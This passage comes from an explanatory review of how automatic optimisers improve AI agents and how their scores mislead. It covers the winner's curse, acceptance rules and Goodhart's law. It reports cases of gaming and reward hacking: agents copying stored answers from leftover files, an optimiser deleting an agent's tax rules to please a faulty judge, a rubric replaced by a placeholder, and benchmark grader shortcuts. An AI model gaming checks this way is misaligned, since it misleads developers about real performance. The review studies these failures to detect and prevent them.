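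The name is also generous, because the researchers took the rules from the optimiser's prompt. A fairer test would have someone read the failed trajectories and write rules without seeing that prompt. Still, the rules are simple enough that a developer who had sorted the citations by cause could plausibly have found most of them. Either way, it makes sense to delete the copied answers before release, because they make the prompt longer and can go out of date.

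### Itemised feedback or a single number

During the main search, the model that rewrote the prompts received a separate score for each citation measure, along with the judge's reasons for marking down the weakest citations. Lumer and colleagues then varied this feedback. They ran two searches for each type of feedback and tested the resulting prompts on 120 held-out tasks.

| Feedback during the search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
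| --- | --- | --- |
| Itemised | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Itemised, with scores on only three levels | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Itemised, with each answer scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| A single number | +0.040 | −0.021 |

A model given only a report's score of 0.6 has to guess what was wrong with the report. If it is also told that the second citation leads to a page about the right company but the wrong year, it can write a rule to prevent that mistake. Finer scales and repeated scoring made no clear difference to the held-out gain, although repeated scoring made the two searches' results more similar.

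Two searches per type are too few to measure these effects precisely. The negative result is especially weak because one of the two single-number searches found no improvement to accept, so the average of −0.021 comes from one rewritten prompt. It is safer to conclude that a single number produced no gain than that it made the agent worse. The single-number condition removed both the separate scores and the judge's reasons, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

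For an evaluation agent like Accenture's, this makes the written feedback at least as important to an optimiser as the scores. But detailed feedback can reveal answers, as it did in the Quran study.

*FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles this risk by withholding the evidence behind some scores. In its test, an agent builds an investment strategy for a simulated customer, who reveals each preference only when the agent asks. The evaluator scores each session on 45 measures and usually includes its evidence, but omits the evidence when it would reveal the customer's strategy.

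Using a memory it updated after each report, Claude Code failed all ten tasks at the first attempt but eventually passed each one, after a median of 34.5 sessions. It practised each task only until it passed once, so this doesn't show that it would pass again or could handle a new customer. Its memory may also have kept preferences the customer revealed in earlier sessions.

### Optimising the same agent twice

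Developers usually optimise an agent more than once, because new failures keep appearing. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested what happens when an agent is optimised a second time. They compared RELAI-VCL, made by their employer RELAI.ai, with GEPA and Meta-Harness on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Each optimiser started with the same agent, based on GPT-5.5, and had 200 runs to improve it on 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues then added ten new tasks and tested the agents on all 22 before any further changes. Finally, each optimiser had another 200 runs to improve its own agent on the full set. Every test ran each task twice. The table gives the number of successful runs, and the column for the new tasks is the second column minus the first.

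| | 12 original tasks (24 runs) | All 22 tasks before the second search (44 runs) | The 10 new tasks alone (20 runs) | All 22 tasks after the second search (44 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 15 (62.5%) | 25 (56.8%) | 10 | 25 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 (70.8%) | 24 (54.5%) | 7 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 (66.7%) | 30 (68.2%) | 14 | 26 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 (79.2%) | 32 (72.7%) | 13 | 34 (77.3%) |

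Wang and colleagues conclude that gains built up only for RELAI-VCL, the one optimiser that rejects regressions during the search, but the differences are too small to support this. They describe GEPA's agent as falling below the starting agent on the 22 tasks, a difference of one run out of 44. On the new tasks, which are the fairest test because no optimiser had used them, Meta-Harness slightly outperformed RELAI-VCL. After the second search, RELAI-VCL was two runs ahead of GEPA on tasks that both had used for optimisation.

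RELAI-VCL also had a wider search, since it could edit the agent's prompts, tools, memory and code, while this version of GEPA could edit only prompts. (A version of GEPA that could also edit code failed to produce a working candidate.) Wang and colleagues didn't test RELAI-VCL without its no-regression rule, so their results don't separate the effect of the rule from that of the wider search.

The optimisers' changes are more informative than the scores. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first search and 195 after the second, mostly with lessons about particular tasks. These lessons resemble the memorised answers in the research agent's prompt and would explain a poor result on new tasks. RELAI-VCL added general checks for the agent to run before declaring a task complete. Meta-Harness made the agent better at detecting when a command had finished and at handling badly formed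 tool calls. Both improvements could plausibly help with any terminal task.

In the second search, every version that Meta-Harness produced did worse than the one it already had, and the final agent passed four fewer runs than before. Keeping the old version would have avoided this drop.

### Gains in one place and losses in another

The held-out set in the research agent study contained new topics but the same kind of task. An optimised agent may also have to do other kinds of task, and an edit that helps with one kind can harm performance on another. In an experiment by Ursekar and colleagues, a coding agent added a multi-step verification tool to a simple question-answering agent. The edited agent scored 5.75 percentage points higher on GAIA, whose questions take several steps, but 17.8 points lower on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to the researchers, the tool added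 unnecessary work to questions the agent could have answered directly.

The changes amount to five more right answers out of 87 on GAIA and eight fewer out of 45 on SimpleQA. Ursekar and colleagues also chose this result from many as an example. But the explanation is plausible, and a developer who tested only on GAIA would have missed the drop on SimpleQA. If users also ask simple questions, the selection set needs some too.

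Changing the model can have a similar effect. Ursekar and colleagues ran agents they had optimised with GPT-4.1 mini on other models. One set of edits for retail customer service raised the success rate by 24 points with GPT-4.1 and by 22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Edits for GAIA raised the score by 7 points with GPT-4.1 but lowered it by 6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who switches models should therefore test the optimised agent against the original again.

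### Can models improve their own harness?

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models write and revise the software through which they act. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher for completing levels in few moves compared with people.

Each model wrote a harness from scratch and used it to play five development games. It then received the scores and trajectories and could revise any of the code. It did this twice, with no human help. Lehmann and Vahdati tested every version on 20 other games. Nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, with three separate attempts each, gave 27 harnesses.

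Some models could already build excellent harnesses. Those that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6, while some weaker models stayed close to zero. Revisions were much less dependable. After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.4 points on the development games but only 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the other 20 games, where 15 harnesses improved and 12 got worse.

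Many of these changes may be noise, since one unchanged harness's scores had a standard deviation of 4 points over ten tests. But Lehmann and Vahdati retested three harnesses and confirmed that one had improved greatly and another had got much worse. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed problems with its harness's memory and action limit, and the score rose from 29 to 54. At a higher reasoning setting, the same model cut the cost of running its harness from $31 to $7 a game, but the score fell from 44 to 22.

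The models could keep the existing version, but in 54 revisions none of them did. Lehmann and Vahdati instead tried taking whichever of the three versions had scored best on the development games. This kept the original harness in 9 of the 27 cases, cut the number that got worse from 12 to 5, and raised the average gain on the other games to 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.7). They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new harnesses.

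## Choosing which changes to keep

An optimiser that tests several new versions of an agent and keeps the best-scoring one will usually overrate it, even if the judge marks every answer correctly. By chance, each version does a little better or worse on the selection queries than it would on others like them, so the version with the highest score is likely to be one that was lucky. This *winner's curse* probably explains much of the gap between the validation and held-out gains of Lumer and colleagues' research agent.

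### How large the error is

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the error. Suppose an optimiser writes four candidates that are all exactly as good as the incumbent. On average, the best-scoring one will still appear to be better by:

apparent gain = 1.03 × √(noise variance per query / number of queries)

The 1.03 is the average of the highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution. The noise variance is half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results on a query. If two equally good candidates get different results on 10% of queries, the noise variance is 0.05. With 16 queries, the apparent gain is then 1.03 × √(0.05/16), or 5.8 percentage points, about one more query passed. With 256 queries, it is 1.4 points.

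| Apparent gain when no candidate is better | 16 queries | 64 queries | 256 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 4 candidates | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Best of 16 candidates | 9.9 points | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |

If the candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. The real share is the variance in true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Suppose the four candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, about the same as the noise with 16 queries. The winner will score about 8 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will disappear on new queries.

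The error gets worse when most proposals are harmful, because a harmful change is accepted only when noise raises its score above the incumbent's. If a candidate is 5.6 points worse than the incumbent and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, the candidate will come out ahead in 16% of tests. In those tests it will appear to gain about 3 points on average, so its score will overstate the change by about 8.5 points.

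### What happens over a whole search

Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The models sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77) and solved school maths problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model read four of its own failures and wrote four new instructions. The best of these replaced the old instruction if it scored higher on the selection set, which stayed the same in every round. Hu and Tang measured the true accuracy on another 600 queries. For the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each setting eight times.

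In separate runs, they scored every rewrite on the 600 held-out queries. The first rewrite often helped because the starting sentence was bare. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger models wrote somewhat better first rewrites, but most of their later ones also lowered accuracy.

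| Keeping any rewrite that scores higher | True gain, 16 queries | True gain, 256 queries | Final score too high by, 16 queries | Final score too high by, 256 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection queries, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 queries, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A developer who saw only the selection score would have released a version no better than the starting sentence.

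These errors are larger than the 5.8 points in the example because they build up over the rounds. The queries don't change, so a version that wins partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and the next winner has to beat it. With 16 queries, the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten, after allowing for how easy the queries were to begin with.

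An incumbent with an inflated score is hard to replace, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. This is useful because the search rejects many harmful changes, though it may also reject some good ones. In a small experiment on TREC, they drew a fresh selection set of 64 queries for every round. The search then accepted about twice as many changes (33 against 16 over three runs) but ended with a smaller true gain (14.4 points against 21.3). Three runs of one setting can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that fresh queries in every round don't necessarily produce a better agent.

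GEPA's selection scores were also too high. With 16 validation queries, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the true gain was 19.2. On Banking77 it reported 18.8, and the true gain was 1.2. In a second search, which started from a prompt GEPA had already optimised, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 queries, the second search reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the true gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The GEPA paper's results come from separate test queries, so this error doesn't affect them.

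A larger selection set made GEPA's reported scores more accurate but didn't lead to better prompts. With the same budget, GEPA could build a pool of 91 programs when it validated each on 16 queries, but only nine when it used 256. The extra search seems to have made up for the noisier scores. In Hu and Tang's own loops, which tested the same number of rewrites whatever the size of the selection set, using 256 queries instead of 16 led to better instructions on TREC, but took 16 times as much evaluation.

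### Measuring the final gain

The simplest way to correct an inflated estimate of the gain is to score the first and last versions on held-out queries. Hu and Tang did this with 64 queries, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search with 16 queries used. Across 151 runs with 16 selection queries, the search's estimate of its gain was too high by an average of 10.8 points. The estimate from the 64 held-out queries was unbiased on average.

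Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, and the average true gain was only 6.2 points. Sixty-four queries can therefore expose a claimed gain of 25 points when the true gain is 2, but they can't show whether a gain of 3 points is real. Hu and Tang estimate that this would take a few hundred queries. As with any held-out set, nobody should use the result to choose another version.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a more elaborate check, SIREN, for developers who finish a search with several promising versions. SIREN repeatedly splits a separate pool of queries in two. It uses the scores on one part to weight the versions and the other part to measure how well the weighted versions perform, so no query serves both purposes in the same split. It then averages the results over all the splits and calculates a confidence interval.

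Its result with the settings used in the main experiments is close to the average of the shortlist, though, while most developers want an estimate for the one version they will release. Versions that score 80% and 70%, for example, get weights of about 52% and 48%. Changing the settings can put more weight on the leader, but the simplest way to estimate the released version's quality is still to choose it first and then test it on untouched queries.

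### Good candidates that selection misses

Hu and Tang's tasks need only one response from a model. Agents that take many steps vary more from run to run, which makes selection harder. Zeng, Lan and colleagues studied this in *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), with 1,030 optimisation runs across seven optimisers (including GEPA and Meta-Harness), six models and four sets of agent tasks. They argue that optimisers often propose useful changes, and that recognising them is the harder problem.

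Zeng and colleagues wanted to see what an optimiser proposes before any selection, so they had one write 100 *skills* (pieces of written advice for the agent) based on ten tasks in Terminal-Bench. They then tested every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The agent passed 57.5% of its attempts with the best skill, against an average of 49.2% for all 100. This comparison is itself subject to the winner's curse, since luck could account for much of the lead of the best of 100 skills.

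Zeng and colleagues allowed for this in a second analysis. They calculated the success rate from picking the best skill for each task, then repeated the calculation for 100 imaginary skills of equal quality. The success rate was 3.3 points higher with the real skills. Some skills were therefore useful, but the true benefit was much smaller than it appeared from the raw scores.

Zeng and colleagues next tested whether common selection methods could find the better skills. Each method chose based on one or two attempts with each skill, and the researchers estimated the skill's true quality from the remaining attempts.

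| Selection method | How often it picked the better of two skills |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% |
| GEPA's method, two attempts | 48.6% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's method, two attempts | 48.6% |
| Model judges reading the trajectory | 45.4–49.0% |

These results are less surprising given how little information one attempt provides. Suppose the agent has a 55% chance of passing a task with one skill and a 50% chance with another. If it tries the task once with each, the better skill wins 27.5% of the time, the worse one wins 22.5%, and the rest are ties. A method that settles ties at random would pick the better skill only 52.5% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that one or two attempts are too few on these tasks, but not that selection would fail with many more.

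Over a whole search, these mistakes raise the recorded scores without improving the agent. Zeng and colleagues retested every intermediate version from 16 searches on Terminal-Bench, eight with GEPA and eight with SkillOpt-Lite, running each version eight times on the same tasks. The gains recorded during the searches were 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the retests the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Since the tasks were the same, the original gains came from lucky attempts rather than from tasks that happened to suit the new version.

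Noise also makes it hard to choose between optimisers. Two searches with the same optimiser produce different agents, so comparing optimisers means allowing for the variation between searches as well as the noise in scoring each agent. A developer choosing between two finished versions faces only the scoring noise.

Across 171 results in nine published papers, new methods beat their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, the score of an agent optimised once and tested once has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Confirming a 3.4-point lead there takes about 23 complete searches with each optimiser, by the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues used for repeated runs (2 × (2.8 × 4.1 / 3.4)²). On the other three sets of tasks, it takes about 5, 10 and 19 searches. Only six of the 171 published results averaged more than one search. Some papers report much larger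 gains, most of which Zeng and colleagues traced to shortcuts in the tests.

Such checks are uncommon in research on self-improving systems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies and found that 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection. Only 22% tested the results of two or more repeats of the whole search. In a random sample coded by hand, the shares were 45% and 14%.

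### Rules for accepting a change

Most optimisers keep a candidate if it scores higher than the incumbent. Stricter rules require more evidence or limit what the optimiser learns from the selection set.

The developer can accept a candidate only if it passes a paired significance test against the incumbent. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test that works like a series of bets, so it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate passes a query, and halves it when only the incumbent passes. It ignores queries that both pass or both fail. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

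ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small models whose instructions contained one deliberately harmful sentence. When the search kept every candidate that scored higher, 30% to 42% of the changes it accepted didn't help on a separate set of 120 problems. PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful sentence and used about 18% fewer evaluations. An ordinary paired test also accepted only that change, so PACE's advantage was mainly that it needed fewer evaluations. Removing the sentence raised scores by more than 50 points, which made the improvement easy to detect.

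The 1-in-20 limit applies to each candidate, so a search that tests 80 useless candidates may accept up to four on average. The limit also holds only if the candidate didn't depend on the queries used to test it. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing the same queries in later rounds, breaks this condition.

In the select-then-confirm method, the developer splits the selection set in half, picks the best candidate on one half, and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other. The second half gives an unbiased result in the first round because it wasn't used to choose the candidate. But each half has fewer queries, so its scores are noisier, and the second half is no longer independent once the search has used it to accept a change.

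Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a rule called the Ladder for machine learning competitions in which entrants can submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the scores it shows. If the margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 70%, an entry that scores 73% is still shown as 70%, and one that scores 76% is shown as 75%. Entrants therefore can't learn from small changes in the score, many of which are noise.

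In the worst case, the error in an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times larger after 10,000 submissions than after 100. Blum and Hardt's upper bound on the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter over the same range. The difference is greatest when somebody deliberately exploits the scores. On real entries to a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were almost the same because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

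**REUSE.** Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, aim to limit the chance of even one *false promotion*, an accepted change that doesn't improve the agent, over a whole search. Their rule, REUSE, tells the optimiser only which candidate it accepted, if any. The optimiser can still study the development set in detail, but all it learns about the selection set is a list of earlier decisions. It is possible to count how many such lists could exist, and REUSE divides a 5% risk of error among all the comparisons that could follow from them. In round *t*, with *p* changes already accepted and *K* candidates per round, each comparison gets:

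risk = 0.05 / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways the *p* accepted changes could be spread over the earlier rounds. REUSE divides the risk between a paired test and a lower limit on the size of the gain.

The standard rises quickly. With four candidates per round and half the risk allocated to the test, a candidate in the first round must change at least ten queries from fail to pass and none from pass to fail. In round 10, after two accepted changes, a candidate must change 27 from fail to pass. A search with 16 selection queries could almost never accept a second change, so REUSE is practical only for developers with large selection sets.

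### Fewer mistakes, but no better agent

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on programs that predict the type of forest cover on a piece of land. A language model proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each rule 30 times and checked every accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples. The table gives the results with a selection set of 2,000 examples.

| Rule | True gain in points | Changes accepted per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
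| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the best if it scores higher | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Paired test, 5% risk split equally over all possible tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE made no false promotions. These accounted for 19% of the changes accepted under the simplest rule and 20.7% under the worst of the other search methods. With 10,000 examples, REUSE again made no false promotions, while the simplest rule made 71.

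Hu and Tang's results seem to point the other way. They compared acceptance rules over whole searches, and the stricter rules they tested didn't reliably improve the final result.

| True gain in points, 16 selection queries | Keep if better | Paired test | Select, then confirm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
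| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

They also tried a rule that used results from an earlier pilot to estimate how much of each apparent gain was real. The rule ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

The two studies are compatible because they emphasise different outcomes. REUSE reduced the number of false promotions, but its final gain was 7.02 points, against 7.04 for the simplest rule. Sun and colleagues therefore also found no advantage in final performance for the stricter rule. The false promotions in their study probably did little harm, because a change that makes a program several points worse is very unlikely to look better on 2,000 examples.

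Strictness limited improvement so much in Hu and Tang's study because the selection set was small. With 16 queries, even a large improvement often fails a significance test. In eight runs on TREC with the smaller model, the paired test accepted two changes, both good, while keep-if-better accepted 22, of which four were harmful. The test avoided the harmful changes but also missed most of the good ones. Similarly, the rule that split its risk equally in Sun and colleagues' study accepted few changes and gained only 2.35 points.

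Lock-in may also have helped keep-if-better. When Hu and Tang looked at single decisions on fresh sets of 16 queries, keep-if-better reduced accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and all the stricter rules did better. The stricter rules lost this advantage in whole searches, which used the same queries throughout. There, an incumbent's inflated score may have kept out many of the harmful changes.

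The choice of rule therefore depends on the consequences of a false promotion. If only the final version will reach users, a developer with a small selection set can keep whatever scores higher during the search, then test the final version on untouched queries and return to the incumbent if it shows no gain. If every accepted change goes straight to users, or someone has to review and maintain it, a strict rule with a large selection set is worth the extra evaluation. REUSE reached the same result with about a quarter as many changes, which also reduces the chances of damaging a quality that the metrics don't cover.

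### Limiting what the optimiser sees

A rule for choosing changes can't make up for unreliable scores. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with agents that enter old Kaggle competitions by writing and improving machine learning programs. In earlier such systems, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. Their results on the real test peaked early and then got worse, which researchers had attributed to overfitting.

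AIRA2 fixes the evaluation before the search begins. It gives the agents 80% of the labelled data, uses 10% to guide the search, and uses the other 10% to choose the final program. The system scores every program itself, and the agents see the scores from the search data but none of its labels.

| Average percentage of human entrants beaten | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents evaluate themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
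| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed evaluation, performance kept improving for the full 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a benefit of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the averages in the table imply.

Separating the search from the final choice contributed little to this, since choosing the final program with the search set instead of the untouched one gave almost the same results. The paper concludes that the earlier agents had suffered more from inconsistent scoring, such as lucky splits of the data and faulty evaluation code, than from memorising the validation data. A second set may matter more in a typical agent test, which has far fewer queries than these competitions have examples.

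Even a fixed, hidden evaluation can leak too much information if it reports many metrics. The Ladder protects a test set because only a new best score changes what the entrant sees. With several metrics, more than one version can be best: one may have the highest accuracy, another the most concise answers and a third the best balance of the two. Reporting all three gives an optimiser more to exploit.

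In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the number of test queries needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of metrics. They also simulated attacks on four well-known language model benchmarks. The attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two models and used the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback included only new records on the overall score, in 49% of trials the final entry came first on the reused queries but not on new ones. This happened in 95% of trials when the feedback included the separate task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on all tasks.

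These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Studies of past Kaggle competitions, which mostly used a single score, found little serious overfitting. An automatic optimiser falls between a deliberate attack and ordinary development, since it isn't designed to cheat but may test far more versions than a person would.

A cautious developer can give the optimiser only a rounded overall score from the selection set, or only the decision to accept or reject, as Sun and colleagues did. The optimiser can still get itemised feedback, which helped Lumer and colleagues' optimiser, from the development set.

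## How the score gets gamed and what stops it

A score can rise through luck, but an optimiser may also raise it without improving the agent by exploiting a fault in the test, such as a judge's tendency to overrate a certain phrase. Testing on new queries exposes a lucky score but often misses this kind of gain, because the same faulty judge or grading code scores the new queries.

### Goodhart's law

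In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. People now apply the idea far more widely, usually phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example from an evaluation loop |
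| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The score is quality plus noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky ones. | The best of 16 equally good candidates looks almost ten points better than the incumbent on 16 queries. |
| Extremal | The score follows quality in the normal range but not far outside it. | Among ordinary answers, longer ones are more complete, so the judge favours length. The optimiser then produces answers far longer than any the developer checked. |
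| Causal | A feature usually accompanies quality but doesn't produce it, and the optimiser changes the feature. | Well-researched answers tend to have more citations. An instruction to add citations raises the score, but the research stays the same. |
| Adversarial | An agent whose aim differs from the developer's acts on the score. | An agent that is trying to pass the test finds the stored answers and copies them. |

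Regressional error, the cause of the winner's curse, affects every imperfect score. If the noise is roughly normal, higher-scoring versions are still better on average. But if the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, pushing it higher can make the true result worse, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

An early measurement of this effect used *reward models*, which learn to predict which answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its labels. When they optimised answers against a small model, the scores it gave kept rising, but the large model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. The fall came later or was milder when the small model was bigger or had more training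 data. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable of adversarial gaming, and warned that the pattern might not hold for models that were.

Later work found the same rise and fall with rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. On those questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In a similar test on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

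An imperfect judge doesn't always cause a decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge still ranks answers correctly if it adds the same amount to every score. The risk depends on whether the optimiser can reach answers that the judge overrates more than others.

### Four incidents from prompt optimisation

The study in which Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric also describes failures from several months of running optimisers on contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. Four of these failures show different ways a score can go wrong.

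In early tests, agents could open files left over from previous evaluations, some of which contained the expected answers. Agents that found the answers scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% in a clean setting without those files. Across six suites, agents with stored answers scored 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. These gaps may overstate the effect of the stored answers, because the clean setting also removed the agents' file tools. This made some cases time out until Wahi changed the instructions.

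In the second incident, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation used terms that made it more likely to pass. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects.

The third began when faulty software wrongly labelled an agreement as compliant, even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

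In the fourth incident, Wahi was optimising a judge of code quality to bring its scores closer to reference scores. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning scores in the expected format. The program that read its output silently recorded every missing score as 3 out of 5. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step promoted the broken prompt.

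A constant score can beat a lenient judge on average error. Suppose experts give four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge's average error is 1.25. Scoring every program 3 has an average error of 0.5, though it doesn't show which programs are better. The developer can prevent this by counting an unreadable output as a failure.

These incidents come from one author's account of private systems, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, mostly fewer than 20. Wahi again used a single model family, ran each test once, and recorded problems as they came up instead of searching for them systematically. The incidents show that such failures happen, but we can't estimate from them how often.

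### Large published gains that came from the test

Public benchmarks have similar faults. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains that optimisers had achieved across 12 benchmarks and three models, and traced many of these gains to shortcuts. A *shortcut* is a behaviour that raises scores on many tasks at once without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

They looked for shortcuts in two ways. First, they read the optimised agent's instructions, picked the rule that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that rule to the original agent. Second, they repaired the test and scored both agents again. The table shows four of the results.

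| Score (%) | Original agent | Optimised agent | Original plus one sentence | Original, repaired test | Optimised, repaired test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 nano | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| LiveMathematicianBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.4 | 71.0 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 85.9 |

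The grading program for AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, accepted only a bare whole number, so it rejected correct answers with formatting around them. The original agent could already solve most of the problems, and the optimiser mainly taught it to leave out the formatting.

In SpreadsheetBench, the grading program read every cell that contained a formula as empty, so the shortcut was to write the calculated value instead of a formula. In LiveMathematicianBench, 85 of the multiple-choice questions include the option that a stronger result than the others can be proven. That option is correct in all 85, so an agent can answer them without doing any maths. The repaired scores use only questions without that option.

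HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that require several documents to answer. Its scoring marked correct answers wrong when their wording differed from the reference. Fixing the scoring removed almost half of the gain in the table. The rest was a real improvement from better retrieval.

Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, adding one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Zeng and colleagues chose each sentence after reading the optimised instructions, so this shows that one sentence was usually enough to recover most of the gain, but not that the optimiser had found nothing else. Eight of the 12 benchmarks had a shortcut in their evaluation, and removing the shortcuts cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8.

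The faults skewed scores in different directions. The AIME and SpreadsheetBench graders scored the original agents too low, so the optimised agents' scores were about right, but their improvement was much smaller than it appeared. LiveMathematicianBench scored the optimised agent too high. Learning the right format can still be useful to a developer if another program has to read the answers, but the developer could add an instruction such as "give only the number" without an optimiser.

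Optimisers are good at finding shortcuts because a change that helps on most tasks stands out from the noise. With the faulty SpreadsheetBench grader, writing values instead of formulas added about 30 points, and one of the optimisers found this shortcut in all eight of its searches on GPT-5.4 nano. The repaired grader couldn't calculate some spreadsheet functions, so the shortcut still added about 6 points, but only 2 of 12 agents optimised with that grader kept it.

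A large gain from one change can be a real improvement rather than a shortcut. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two optimisers raised scores by 16 to 32 points with two of the models, largely because the original agent could see only the last two steps of its history. One search that changed only this setting gained 29 points. A sudden jump is therefore a reason to find out what changed before deciding whether to keep the change.

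### Five safeguards

Wahi now uses five safeguards, each aimed at a different route to a false score.

| Safeguard | How it works | Failure it addresses | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
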